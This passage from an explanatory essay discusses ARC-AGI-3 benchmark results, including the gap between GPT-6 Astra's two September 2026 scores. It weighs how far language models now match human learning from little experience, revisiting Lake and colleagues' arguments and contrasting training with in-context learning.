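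The game example is now much weaker. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them, while the best of the leading models at the time scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the shared software that the foundation uses to run models from different companies. It scored 99.9% on the same day with other software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the context.

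On this test, AI has moved quickly towards the human ability to learn a new task from little experience. The difference between the two September scores suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of a long record rather than in working out the rules. But the scores can't show that the model learns as a person does. It may have practised on many similar puzzles in training, and it could score highly while exploring a game quite differently from a person.

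Lake and colleagues' point about changing goals no longer separates people from machines so clearly either, since a user can give a language model a new goal in one sentence. Their point about learning from a single example still held for the networks that Lee and DiCarlo tested, but may not hold for newer ones. The difference in total experience between people and machines has grown since 2017. It is still unclear whether models build the causal understanding that Lake and colleagues described, because we can't tell from a good score how a model reached it.

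A language model learns in two ways, and neither alone matches human learning. Training has lasting effects, but it is slow and can damage old skills. Learning in context is fast but temporary. A person who works out a new game in the afternoon can usually still play it the next morning, and hasn't forgotten how to play chess.
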